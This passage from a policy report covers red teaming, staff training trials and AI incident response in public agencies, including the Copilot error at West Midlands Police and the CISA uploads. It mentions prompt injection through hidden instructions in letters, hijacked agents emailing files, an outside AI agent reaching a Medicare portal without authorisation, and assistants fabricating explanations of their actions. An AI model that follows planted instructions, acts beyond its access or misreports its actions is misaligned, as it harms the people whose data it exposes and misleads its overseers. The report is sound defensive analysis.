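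According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further competitions throughout 2026, and a three-week contest now pays people to attack the software that companies use to run AI agents. Reflection, which developed Beam, is one of the sponsors and calls the contest the most realistic challenge so far. Success rates from working products would be more useful to an agency than rates from simulations, though the tests would still not cover the agency's own files and permissions.

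Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough. Like supporters of cyber hygiene, they recommend limiting what agents can do and isolating untrusted text. Problems found in red teaming are therefore a good reason to reduce an assistant's access, but a clean report does little to justify letting it read an entire shared drive.

### Criticisms of the practice itself

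Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate too much on models and neglect the organisations that use them. They would have a red team start before development, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the organisation retires the system. In a benefits office, such a team would also check whether caseworkers have time to read the original letters, which it could not learn by only sending prompts to the assistant.

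Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, reach a similar view after 26 interviews and observations at three public events. They point out that military and security red teams have long looked for gaps in organisations as well as technical flaws. Members of the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance contributed to both papers, so the two works are not fully independent.

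Supporters can reply that good exercises already look beyond the model, as Microsoft's did, and that an agency can include folder permissions and caseworkers' habits in its own. Testers can also repeat a narrow test to check whether a specific fix worked, which is harder to do with a finding that managers were too optimistic about staff workloads.

The criticism applies strongly to an agency that tests only a model and then calls its service safe, but much less to one that tests the whole deployment. Majumdar and colleagues want broader red teaming, which they admit would be difficult to coordinate. They do not test whether their approach prevents more failures than a narrower exercise, so an agency would have to take that benefit partly on trust.

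Another criticism is that "red teaming" has no agreed meaning. Feffer and colleagues found that exercises differed in their purpose, testers, access to the model and use of the results. They consider red teaming a valuable general idea, but say that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". An agency could call either an afternoon of casual prompts or a month of attacks by specialists "red teaming", and the public could not easily tell which it had done.

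*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop that the policy research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held in September 2023 to inform the UK government. Participants thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but weak at finding unknown or chronic ones. They recommended that any legal requirement focus on risk management as a whole rather than on a single method.

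Chronic risks develop too slowly for a short exercise to catch. For example, caseworkers might gradually stop reading original letters because the summaries are usually right. Wallich, the former AISI risk manager, told GovInsider that small gaps in safety do not look like a problem until they accumulate. He uses the term "AI safety debt" for the gap between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs.

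Supporters have a good answer on standards but not on chronic risks. FAR.AI has published a minimum set of attacks that leading models should withstand, and Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise. Suppliers may prepare for a fixed list of attacks and remain vulnerable to others, so it would be better to standardise the reporting. Each report could state the version tested, the testers' access, the number of attempts, the serious failures and the results of retesting, while testers stayed free to invent new attacks. Chronic risks, such as slow changes in how staff work, need monitoring after launch.

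Singh and colleagues also object that public events let people test only systems that companies have already built. Participants can show that a chatbot gives biased answers, but they have no say in whether anyone should have built it or what it should do. Singh and colleagues describe this as an imbalance of power, though they value the events for teaching people about the technology and its failures.

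Supporters would say that someone has to test the finished product because staff and the public will use it. Changes are sometimes still possible at that stage. The 2025 competition included several models before their release, and an agency can still change a finished assistant's instructions or permissions, or refuse to buy it. But a public event is a poor way to decide whether a benefits office should use AI to assess claims at all. The office should consult claimants and caseworkers about that before it signs a contract.

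### Evidence that would settle the matter

A good trial would compare similar deployments with and without red teaming. For example, if 40 benefits offices were about to launch the same kind of assistant, the organisers could randomly choose 20 for a red-team exercise followed by repairs. The other 20 would spend the same number of staff hours on ordinary testing and on correcting permissions. If the hours were not equal, a good result for red teaming might show only that extra work helps.

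A new team would then attack all 40 assistants without knowing which offices had been through the exercise. The team would spend the same amount of time attacking each assistant and could adapt its methods as it learned. The organisers would record how long the first serious success took, how much restricted information the team reached and whether the assistant could still do its normal work. They would repeat the attacks six months later to see whether any benefit lasted after changes to the model and the files.

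If the red-teamed assistants resisted attack for much longer than the others, supporters of red teaming would have the evidence they now lack. If both groups failed equally quickly, the offices would do better to spend the money on permissions. Real incidents would be the most relevant measure, but serious ones may be too rare to compare across 40 offices, and offices with better logs would probably report more of them.

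As a much cheaper first step, governments could publish the number of serious findings after each exercise, the share fixed by the deadline and the share of fixes that survived new attacks by different testers. These figures would help attackers very little, so the need to keep the attacks secret is a weak reason to withhold the figures.

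## Whether training changes what staff do

Researchers have measured the effects of training much better than the effects of red teaming, but most of the evidence is about phishing. A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get someone to click a harmful link or reveal a password. Many employers use short online courses to teach staff to spot these emails, and agencies teach staff about AI in the same way. Several large trials have tested whether the phishing courses change what people do at work.

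AI errors may be harder to resist than phishing emails. An employee can usually ignore a suspicious email without consequence, but a caseworker who has asked for a draft letter wants to use it. The draft also comes from a tool that is usually right and that the employer has told staff to use, whereas a phishing email comes from a stranger pretending to be a colleague. Still, both tasks require busy people to keep looking for something that is absent most of the time, so the phishing trials are a reasonable guide to how well a short course can keep them looking.

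### The trial at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent its staff simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, which covers 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. The study used ten different emails, on subjects such as a suspended account, a shared document and a traffic fine. Each person received one email a month, and clicking the link counted as a failure.

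The centre randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, a click opened a training page:

- general advice on a static page
- general advice with interactive questions
- a static page about the email the person had just clicked on
- interactive questions about that email.

Training reduced failures only slightly. On average across the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. If an agency sent one such email to 10,000 people, training would prevent about 170 clicks, but about 1,200 people would still click.

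Readers may see this result reported as 1.7%, 2% or 9.5%. The first two are the same absolute reduction, which Ho and colleagues round up to 2% in their introduction. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* says that training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2%, which could be mistaken for a relative reduction. The relative reduction was 9.5%, measured as a fall in the odds of failing.

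The choice of email affected how many people clicked far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to reset their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, which shows that many who avoided the early emails fell for a later one. It does not show that people were getting worse, because a running total cannot fall.

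Without a control group, a few easy emails at the end could have made the training look very successful. An agency that evaluates an AI course by counting errors before and after it has a similar problem. If the supplier improves the model in the meantime, errors will fall and the agency will credit the course.

Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half ended within 10 seconds. The training also reached few people each month, because only those who clicked saw a training page.

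People who finished an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who received interactive training but did not finish it. Ho and colleagues warn that this may reflect who chose to finish, since careful people are probably more likely to complete a course and less likely to click. They have some evidence against that explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who did not. But finishing interactive training required answering every question, which may have selected more conscientious people than reaching the end of a page did. Even if everyone gained the full benefit, a failure rate of 12% would fall only to about 10%.

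Each extra static training session that people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, so the difference may reflect those people more than the training, although the same pattern did not appear with interactive sessions.

The trial also compared employees by how recently they had taken the compulsory annual security course, which included material on phishing. Those who had taken it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This part of the study is weaker because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. A benefit that lasted for years would produce the same result. But previous research found that people's scores on security quizzes return to their old level within about five months, which makes such a benefit unlikely. The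 result also fits the US Army's stated reason for cutting its own annual course.

Ho and colleagues studied one organisation and counted only clicks. They did not check whether trained staff reported suspicious emails sooner, which may matter more.

### What other phishing studies found

Two studies led by Daniele Lain had similarly modest results, according to Ho and colleagues' summary. The first, published in 2022, covered 14,000 employees of a large organisation over 15 months. Some who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a page of advice and were offered an optional exercise. They failed later tests more often than people who received no training.

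The second study, published in 2024, involved fewer people and found a small improvement from training. But people who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again did just as well, so the useful part may have been the reminder that phishing exists. Training worked no better when it was compulsory or when people were rewarded for taking it.

If the same is true of AI, an agency could get much of the benefit of a course from a well-timed message. For example, when a caseworker exports a draft letter, the software could show a reminder to check the appeal deadline. A message that appears every time would probably be as easy to ignore as the training pages were, so the agency should show it only for documents where a mistake would do real harm.

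Older studies were more favourable to training. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers spent several minutes on material that employees often closed immediately. Some workplace studies found that failures fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison. A study of 7,089 organisations in Korea found that those which spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, but organisations that take training seriously may also be better at patching and access control.

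### Doctors who had AI training

Trials of whether people accept wrong AI answers have been easier to run in medicine, because researchers can plant an error in a diagnosis and see who believes it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such a trial with doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered writing prompts and evaluating output critically. The planted errors were meant to be ones a trained doctor could identify.

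Forty-four doctors took part in the study between June and August 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the doctors had access to correct suggestions for every case, while the other half had access to suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

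Doctors who were given flawed AI suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* concludes that even trained doctors are vulnerable to automation bias. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* also cites earlier research suggesting that training does not "reliably" eliminate the problem.

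The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, or about the same. The gap between the groups also mixes two effects. Wrong suggestions may have misled some doctors, but the other group had correct suggestions for all six cases and would probably have scored higher even if nobody had believed a wrong one. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

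In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 doctors who had taken 20 hours of AI training scored an average of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. This is fair evidence that AI can help trained people a lot, but the trial had no untrained group either, so the benefit may have come entirely from the tool.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' answers with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But doctors resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation and only 35% of wrong advice with one. The cases with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole drop.

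This is a problem for courses that teach staff to check an answer by opening its source. An AI assistant in a benefits office might cite a real page of guidance that gives the appeal deadline for a different benefit. A caseworker who opens the page will find the deadline the assistant gave, and may feel more confident in a letter that is wrong. Staff also need to learn to check whether the source applies to the case.

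Changing the software may help people who have already had training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each suggestion, calculated from evaluations by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions.

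The trial was small, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The benefit would also depend on the other models detecting the error, and a green light beside a wrong answer could make matters worse. But the trial did isolate the effect of the warnings, since all the doctors were trained and only some saw the warnings.

None of these trials tested public servants, who might do better or worse. They might catch more errors because they can look up some answers, such as an appeal deadline, while doctors often have no single page that settles a diagnosis. But these doctors were experts with 20 hours of AI training, and Australia's standard course for government staff lasts at most half an hour. If skilled professionals still made these mistakes after 20 hours, the shorter course is unlikely to do much better.

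### The Copilot error at West Midlands Police

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England included an unchecked AI error in its advice to Birmingham's safety advisory group, which considers risks at public events. The advice concerned a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force's written report for the group's meeting on 24 October said that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

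The source of the error became public in January 2026. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reported that someone he interviewed had traced it to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office inspects police forces in England and Wales.

The group decided on 16 October to exclude Maccabi fans, before it received the report containing the invented match, so the match did not cause that decision. But the force had also sent a letter on 10 October with questionable claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of those claims came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The committee, a group of MPs, criticised the force for failing to do basic checks on what it received.

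Cooke's main criticism was that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, had affected the force's view of the fans. He listed eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report and attributed only the invented match to Copilot. Others overstated accounts from Dutch police and official reports, so checking the AI output more carefully would not have been enough to fix the report.

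The force already had a procedure that might have caught the error. Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Anyone could also have found the mistake in a minute or two by looking up West Ham's results for that date.

The force then took weeks to explain what had happened. On 1 December, the chief constable told MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he said the force did not use AI and the error came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not known about Copilot when he gave evidence, although others in the force knew by 6 January.

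If the author had marked the passage as AI-generated, senior officers would have known what to check and the chief constable could have given a correct answer. The Australian interviewees rarely marked their AI-assisted work, so the problem is probably not limited to one police force.

Staff had also used Copilot without authorisation. The force was considering AI but had not yet approved it, according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a copy of a Commons debate. An agency that trains staff only when it launches an approved tool will miss those already using AI. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the force's use of Copilot was still temporarily suspended in March 2026.

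By late August 2026, the IOPC, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, was investigating the former chief constable and others over their conduct, in his case for possible gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

This case shows that an unchecked output can pass through several senior people, each of whom may assume that someone else has verified it. But a single case is not enough to tell whether a training course would have prevented the error.

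### Whether better courses would work

Supporters of training object that researchers have tested poor courses more than good ones. In San Diego, the typical lesson was a web page that the employee closed within seconds. Its failure is weak evidence that an hour of practice with a good teacher would also fail. Ho and colleagues accept part of this point, saying they cannot rule out that live, individual instruction would work much better.

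A better AI course would probably consist mostly of practice. A benefits office could give caseworkers ten draft letters, four with planted errors, and ask them which were safe to send. An instructor would then show them what they had missed and how to find it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot with a similar structure, in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

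Giving 1,000 caseworkers the 20 hours of training that the Pakistani doctors received would take 20,000 staff hours, about what a dozen full-time employees work in a year. An agency might justify that for people who decide claims, but probably not for everyone who uses an AI assistant to edit meeting notes.

The supporters' objection is reasonable, but anyone can call a course poor after it fails. Supporters should therefore say before a trial which course they consider good and what result would change their minds. They also have to count the people who never finish, because an agency pays to train its whole staff and needs to know the effect on all of them, including those who click through the course without paying attention.

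Agencies could test their own courses at little extra cost. Many have to train all their staff by a deadline and cannot do it in one day, so they could choose at random which half of their staff goes first. After the first half had taken the course, and before the second half did, both would check the same set of drafts containing planted errors. The difference between their results would show what the course had achieved. A second set of drafts three months later would show how much the first group had retained. By then the others would have taken the course too, so the agency would need to compare the first group with its own earlier score on drafts of similar difficulty.

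### What training can and cannot be expected to do

Training could realistically help staff follow rules about data, because a personnel officer deciding whether to paste a grievance file into a chatbot faces a single choice with a clear right answer. This is a judgement based on the task, since the trials above did not test data rules. The phishing studies suggest that a reminder on the screen where people paste text may help as much as another lesson.

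Training can probably also improve reporting, which works even if most people don't do it. If 20 employees see an assistant start to quote restricted files, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that the security team will hear from at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Lain's first study found that some employees report phishing emails quickly, which can help an organisation stop an attack sent to many people. This only works if staff don't expect to be punished for admitting that they used the tool badly.

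Staff can also realistically check an answer against a source that is independent of the assistant and quick to consult. West Ham's results and an official table of appeal deadlines are both examples. A course can give staff a short list of what to check in each kind of document, such as names, dates, sums of money and whether anything cited exists. They should look these up themselves when they can, because a link supplied by the assistant may lead to a page that supports the wrong answer.

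Training does much less to keep people alert for months. The Pakistani doctors had to stay alert for only 75 minutes. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error, a caseworker who handles 20 drafts a day will receive about one such draft a week. An agency should expect attention to fade and have a second person check a sample of finished letters, especially those that could cost a claimant money.

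Time pressure makes careful checking harder, although the evidence for this is not clear-cut. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The 560 assessments also included cases with good advice, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Time pressure left the 7% rate about the same but seemed to make the experts' errors larger.

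Training does not give staff more time to check letters. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 20 letters a day takes an hour. If a manager has already counted that hour as time saved by AI, staff cannot do the checks properly, however good their training was.

Staff cannot learn to detect instructions that their software does not show them. They may notice an odd result, but an attacker can request a plausible one, and in a data theft such as EchoLeak the answer may look normal. An agency should therefore set its assistant's permissions on the assumption that no user will notice the attack.

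## How agencies detect and handle AI incidents

If no user notices an attack, the agency has to learn of it some other way, such as from its logs, an automatic alert or a call from the supplier. It then has to stop the damage and work out what happened. Security teams already have procedures for this, and most also suit AI tools. The main differences are what counts as evidence and who holds it.

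*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) revises NIST's standard 2012 guide to incident response. The 2012 edition treated incident response as a separate job for a specialist team, which usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people across the organisation, so Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as anyone learns them. They leave out detailed instructions because these change too often and vary too much between organisations. An agency therefore has to write its own procedure for an AI tool.

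### What counts as an incident

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US law. An incident is an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks a law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. An imminent threat of either also counts. A personnel officer who breaks the rules by pasting a grievance file into a free chatbot has therefore caused an incident, even if no outsider reads the file.

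A letter with the wrong appeal deadline does not fit this definition well, because nobody has broken in and the caseworker may have followed every rule. But the claimant could still lose money. If only the complaints team hears about the error, the agency may not connect it with 40 similar letters sent after the same model update.

An agency should therefore define incidents more broadly to include seriously wrong output, and decide which team leads on each kind. It does not need to investigate every hallucination. A caseworker who spots an invented date in a draft can correct it and send a short report, but the agency needs to respond if the same error is in letters it has already sent.

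### Preparation

Someone needs the authority to switch the tool off at night or at a weekend. Nelson and colleagues say the incident policy should name the roles that can disconnect or shut down technology. The person on call may hesitate to switch off an assistant that a whole department uses, so engineers should build switches in advance that disable only part of it. These could turn off email for every agent, remove one folder from the search, or stop the assistant from reading outside documents.

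The agency also needs an up-to-date list of its AI tools, including agents that staff have built. For each tool, the list should give the owner, the model version, the documents and accounts the tool can access, and the supplier's emergency contact. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories that update automatically, partly because they help find software that staff use without approval. A list updated by hand would soon be out of date on GenAI.mil, where staff have created hundreds of thousands of agents.

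Nelson and colleagues want the supplier's contract to state what information each side must share and what the supplier may do without asking, such as deactivating a service immediately. They also give high priority to exercises that include suppliers. A rehearsal for the benefits office might start with a caseworker reporting that the assistant has quoted a fraud file. The organisers could then measure how long it takes to get the supplier's logs, and check whether anyone can turn off the file search without turning off everything else.

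### Detection

Security software often looks for malicious programs and strange logins. A hijacked assistant may involve neither, because it uses its normal account to open files it is allowed to access. Monitoring for AI tools therefore needs to compare what the tool does with the task it was given. An assistant that opens payroll records while summarising a claimant's letter should trigger an alert, even though each step is permitted.

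Software will rarely detect a wrong appeal deadline, so the agency depends on staff to report such errors. A "report" button in the assistant could automatically attach the conversation, the retrieved files and the model version, which most users would not know how to find. If 1% of 10,000 users sent a report each month and each report took ten minutes to read, reviewing them would take about 17 hours a month, which is little staff time even if most reports turn out to be harmless.

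Reports are also more useful when read together. If one caseworker reports that the tool gave a wrong deadline, they may have typed a confusing question, but three such reports from different offices on the same day suggest a fault in the tool or its documents. Whoever reads the reports should tell the senders what came of them, since people who never hear back will probably stop reporting.

Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for attacks early. The signs may be clearer later, but by then the attack may have spread much further. They also want outsiders to have a way to report possible incidents.

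### The uploads at CISA

An alert does little good if the data has already left, as happened at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026) relied on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. Their account and CISA's statement give the following timeline:

- May 2025: Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA and became its acting director. Soon afterwards he asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which DHS blocked for other employees at the time, according to three of the officials.
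- Mid-July 2025: Gottumukkala used ChatGPT for the last time, according to CISA.
- August 2025: Automated sensors flagged his uploads, according to all four officials. One of them said there were several warnings in the first week alone. Gottumukkala met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel about the matter, and senior DHS officials reviewed the possible harm.
- 27 January 2026: Politico published its report.
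- 5 February 2026: Senator Chuck Grassley sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers within two weeks.

The files were unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the block to concern that outside systems could keep or reuse sensitive information. DHS's own chatbot, DHSChat, keeps what staff enter inside federal networks.

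The two accounts differ on when the uploads took place. If the sensors raised alerts immediately, Gottumukkala was still uploading files in August and CISA's date is wrong. If the software took weeks to flag the files, both dates could be right, but detection was slow. A log with the time of each upload would settle the question.

Politico's sources said Gottumukkala had pressed for special treatment, while CISA called his permission a temporary exception "granted to some employees", with DHS controls in place. The sensors may have been among those controls. They seem to have triggered alerts, but they did not stop the files from leaving the network.

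The exception removed the block and left the agency relying on Gottumukkala's judgement and the alerts. CISA could have allowed him to type questions while still blocking uploads of marked documents. Politico notes that all federal officials are trained to handle sensitive documents, so training was not enough either.

DHS policy requires security officials to investigate the cause and effect of such an exposure and decide whether disciplinary action is appropriate. Consequences can range from retraining to loss of a security clearance. DHS's involvement in the review was sensible because CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel both worked under Gottumukkala. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

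### Triage and containment

Triage means checking that an incident is real and deciding how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how important the system is, the effect on work and data, how far an attack has gone, who is behind it and how hard recovery will be. They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. For an AI tool, the team should also ask whether other users could get the same result and whether the tool can still act.

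Suppose a benefits office receives three reports on the same morning: its AI assistant used offensive language in a draft, the assistant quoted a fraud file to a junior caseworker, and an AI agent emailed an attachment to an unknown address. The team should stop the agent first, because it may still be sending files. It should deal with the fraud file next, because other caseworkers might also be able to get it, and leave the offensive draft until last.

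Containment stops an incident from spreading. The first steps below are suggestions for common AI incidents, and each has a cost or a weakness.

| Incident | First step | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An employee uploads a file to a public chatbot | Block further uploads and ask the supplier to delete the file | The agency may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone |
| The assistant quotes a restricted file | Remove the folder from the search, then correct its permissions | Staff who need the folder have to open it by hand |
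| A letter contains hidden instructions | Isolate the letter and stop the assistant from reading new ones | Caseworkers have to read letters without summaries |
| An agent sends or deletes files | Revoke its credentials and cancel its waiting tasks | Some work may be left half finished |
| Letters give the wrong deadline | Stop using the assistant for that kind of letter | Drafting takes longer until someone finds the cause |

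Revoking an agent's password may not stop the agent immediately, because it may already have an open session or have started jobs on other systems. Agencies should therefore practise stopping an agent before they need to.

Nelson and colleagues suggest setting a time limit for each containment measure. An emergency workaround might expire within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. Adding "ignore instructions in letters" to the assistant's instructions should count as an emergency workaround. Without an expiry date, the office might treat it as a permanent repair.

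Security teams sometimes let an attack continue in an isolated system so they can watch the attacker. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous and advise asking the legal department first. With a hijacked assistant, it is often safer to give the malicious letter to the red teamers' copy of the system, which holds only invented files, and see what the assistant tries to do.

### Investigation

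Investigators should save the logs, including the prompt, the retrieved files and the model version, before anyone tries to reproduce the fault. An AI agent may keep notes from earlier tasks. Deleting these notes might remove a hidden instruction, but it would also destroy the evidence of how the instruction got there.

A fault may not reappear when someone repeats the prompt, just as a successful attack can fail when red teamers repeat it. A manager who tries the prompt twice and gets a normal answer each time has learned very little, and should not tell the caseworker who reported the fault that they were mistaken.

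Repeating the prompt can also test a different system from the one that failed, because the supplier may have updated the model or someone may have corrected the document that caused the error. Investigators should first supply the saved passages directly to the original model version. If the fault appears, they can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the claimant's letter.

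Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider the cost of keeping the hardware and software they will need to read old evidence. An agency that rents a model cannot keep a copy of it, so it should ask the supplier not to retire the version involved in the incident until the investigation ends. The supplier may refuse or charge for this, which is another reason to cover it in the contract.

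The log of retrieved files is much better evidence of why the assistant quoted the fraud file than the assistant's own explanation. That explanation will probably sound plausible, but the assistant can fabricate it as easily as it can fabricate an audit.

The team must also find out who else the incident affected. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. The benefits office would look for every conversation in which the system retrieved the malicious letter, not just the one a caseworker reported. The supplier may be able to help, because it can compare events across many customers and may see an attack before any of them does.

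A person often takes the last step that leads to an AI incident, but may not be the underlying cause. If a clerk asks a model about travel budgets and gets a list of redundancies, the main problem is the permissions on the folder holding that list. Investigation records need at least as much protection as a red team's logs, because they may also name employees who might have broken rules.

### Notification

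Several groups may need to hear about an incident, and they need different information. Nelson and colleagues distinguish coordination among responders, formal notice to affected people and regulators, public statements, and voluntary sharing with other organisations. Some formal notices have short deadlines. The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act gives agencies seven days to tell Congress about a major incident, and the EU's data protection regulation generally gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data.

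An AI incident can make these deadlines harder to meet, because the agency may not know whose information was in the prompts. A year of chatbot conversations may mention thousands of people in no particular order, without the list of people that a stolen database would have, and the only copy may be in an employee's personal account.

The agency should also contact the company that now has the data. Grassley (2026) asked CISA whether anyone had approached OpenAI about removing Gottumukkala's files and, if not, why not. An agency should be able to answer both questions on the day it discovers such an upload.

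A breach at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state body that helps communities prepare for and recover from disasters, shows how long notification can take:

- March 2025: A contractor uploaded personal information about people in a flood-recovery housing programme to ChatGPT.
- October 2025: The authority announced the breach and said that it might affect up to 3,000 people.

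People waited more than six months for a public warning. How much of that delay was the authority's fault depends on when it learned of the upload. If the contractor used a personal account, the authority would have had no record of the conversation and had to get the details from the contractor or OpenAI. Agencies should therefore require contractors to report such uploads immediately and to keep the conversation until investigators have seen it.

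The third case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme:

- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare portal.
- 10 September 2026: The Australian government learned of the access, 84 days later.

The agent was an outside system reaching a government website, so staff training and restrictions on the government's own assistants would have made no difference. The government could examine the portal's logs and block the agent's connection, but it could not see the agent's instructions or revoke its credentials with OpenAI.

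Twelve weeks is a long time for a site's owner to be unaware of unauthorised access. By then, some of the portal's logs might have expired, and someone else could have got in through the same weakness. A government cannot rely on a contract to require faster reporting, because the AI company may not be a supplier to the site its system reaches. Agencies need a public contact for such reports, but a legal duty on AI companies to report unauthorised access promptly would help more.

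Agencies can also warn one another. CISA's January 2025 AI collaboration playbook describes how AI companies and other organisations can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses. A benefits office could share the wording of a malicious letter, without revealing anything about the claimant, so that another office could search its own files for it.

### Recovery and review

Recovery means restoring the service and checking that it works normally. For an ordinary break-in, this may involve reinstalling software or restoring files from a clean backup. With an AI tool, the team also has to check what its search can find, because restoring last week's mailbox could bring back the malicious email, and the assistant would then read it again.

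Wrong answers can persist in the same way, because the assistant may later retrieve an incorrect summary that staff saved to the shared drive and use it as a source. The office needs to find such documents, correct letters already sent and reconsider any decisions that relied on them. It can then turn features back on one at a time, starting with those that cannot change or send anything.

Nelson and colleagues recommend meeting after an incident, especially a major one, to review what happened and how well the response worked. If the incident involved an AI tool, staff should also ask why the last red-team exercise did not prevent it. The testers need new tests if they never tried the kind of input that caused it, but more testing will not help if they reported the weakness and nobody fixed it.

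After an AI incident, the agency should add the original input to its automatic tests. It should change the staff training course only if staff could have prevented the incident, noticed it or reported it sooner.

The three cases suggest different changes:

| Incident | Next red-team exercise | Next course |
|---|---|---|
| CISA uploads | Use an account with an exception to upload an invented file marked as sensitive. Check whether the software stops it and how soon someone responds to the alert | Before an exception starts, show its holder which data it covers and how to use the approved tool for the rest |
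| New South Wales contractor | Try to move invented personal records from a contractor's device to a public chatbot | Include contractors, and have them practise reporting an upload |
| Medicare portal | Have an outside agent try to enter a copy of the portal without permission | Teach the website and security teams what to ask an AI company for. Ordinary users need no new lesson |

When an agency rehearses an AI incident, it should record how long it takes to detect the incident, contain it and tell the people affected. Repeating the rehearsal six months later would show whether those times had improved. The number of reports from staff is a poor measure on its own, because it may rise when the tool gets worse or when staff become more willing to report problems.

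### The proposed US defence programme

Section 1501 of the US House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which a subcommittee proposed in May 2026, would create a single programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses across the Defense Department. The programme would cover events in which an AI system causes unintended harm, goes beyond its approved limits or performs much worse in realistic use, as well as near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

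This definition suits AI better than the one in NIST's guide because it does not require an attacker or a broken rule. If an assistant gave a commander seriously wrong information, that could count as an incident even if the assistant's security worked perfectly.

One official would receive all the reports and decide whether each incident should be handled locally, by the programme that runs the tool, or across the department. For the last two, the official could coordinate repairs, retesting and limits on use. The most serious incidents would also require a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that the department had made the repairs, though not that they worked, before it continued to use the system.

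Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without being punished for reporting. This protection should encourage people to admit their own mistakes, though it would not excuse those mistakes. The programme would also need a way to get logs and model information quickly, but the text sets no deadline for suppliers to provide them.

The department would report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the action it had taken. These reports could show outsiders whether incidents lead to changes in testing, but the text does not require the department to publish the share of problems it fixed.

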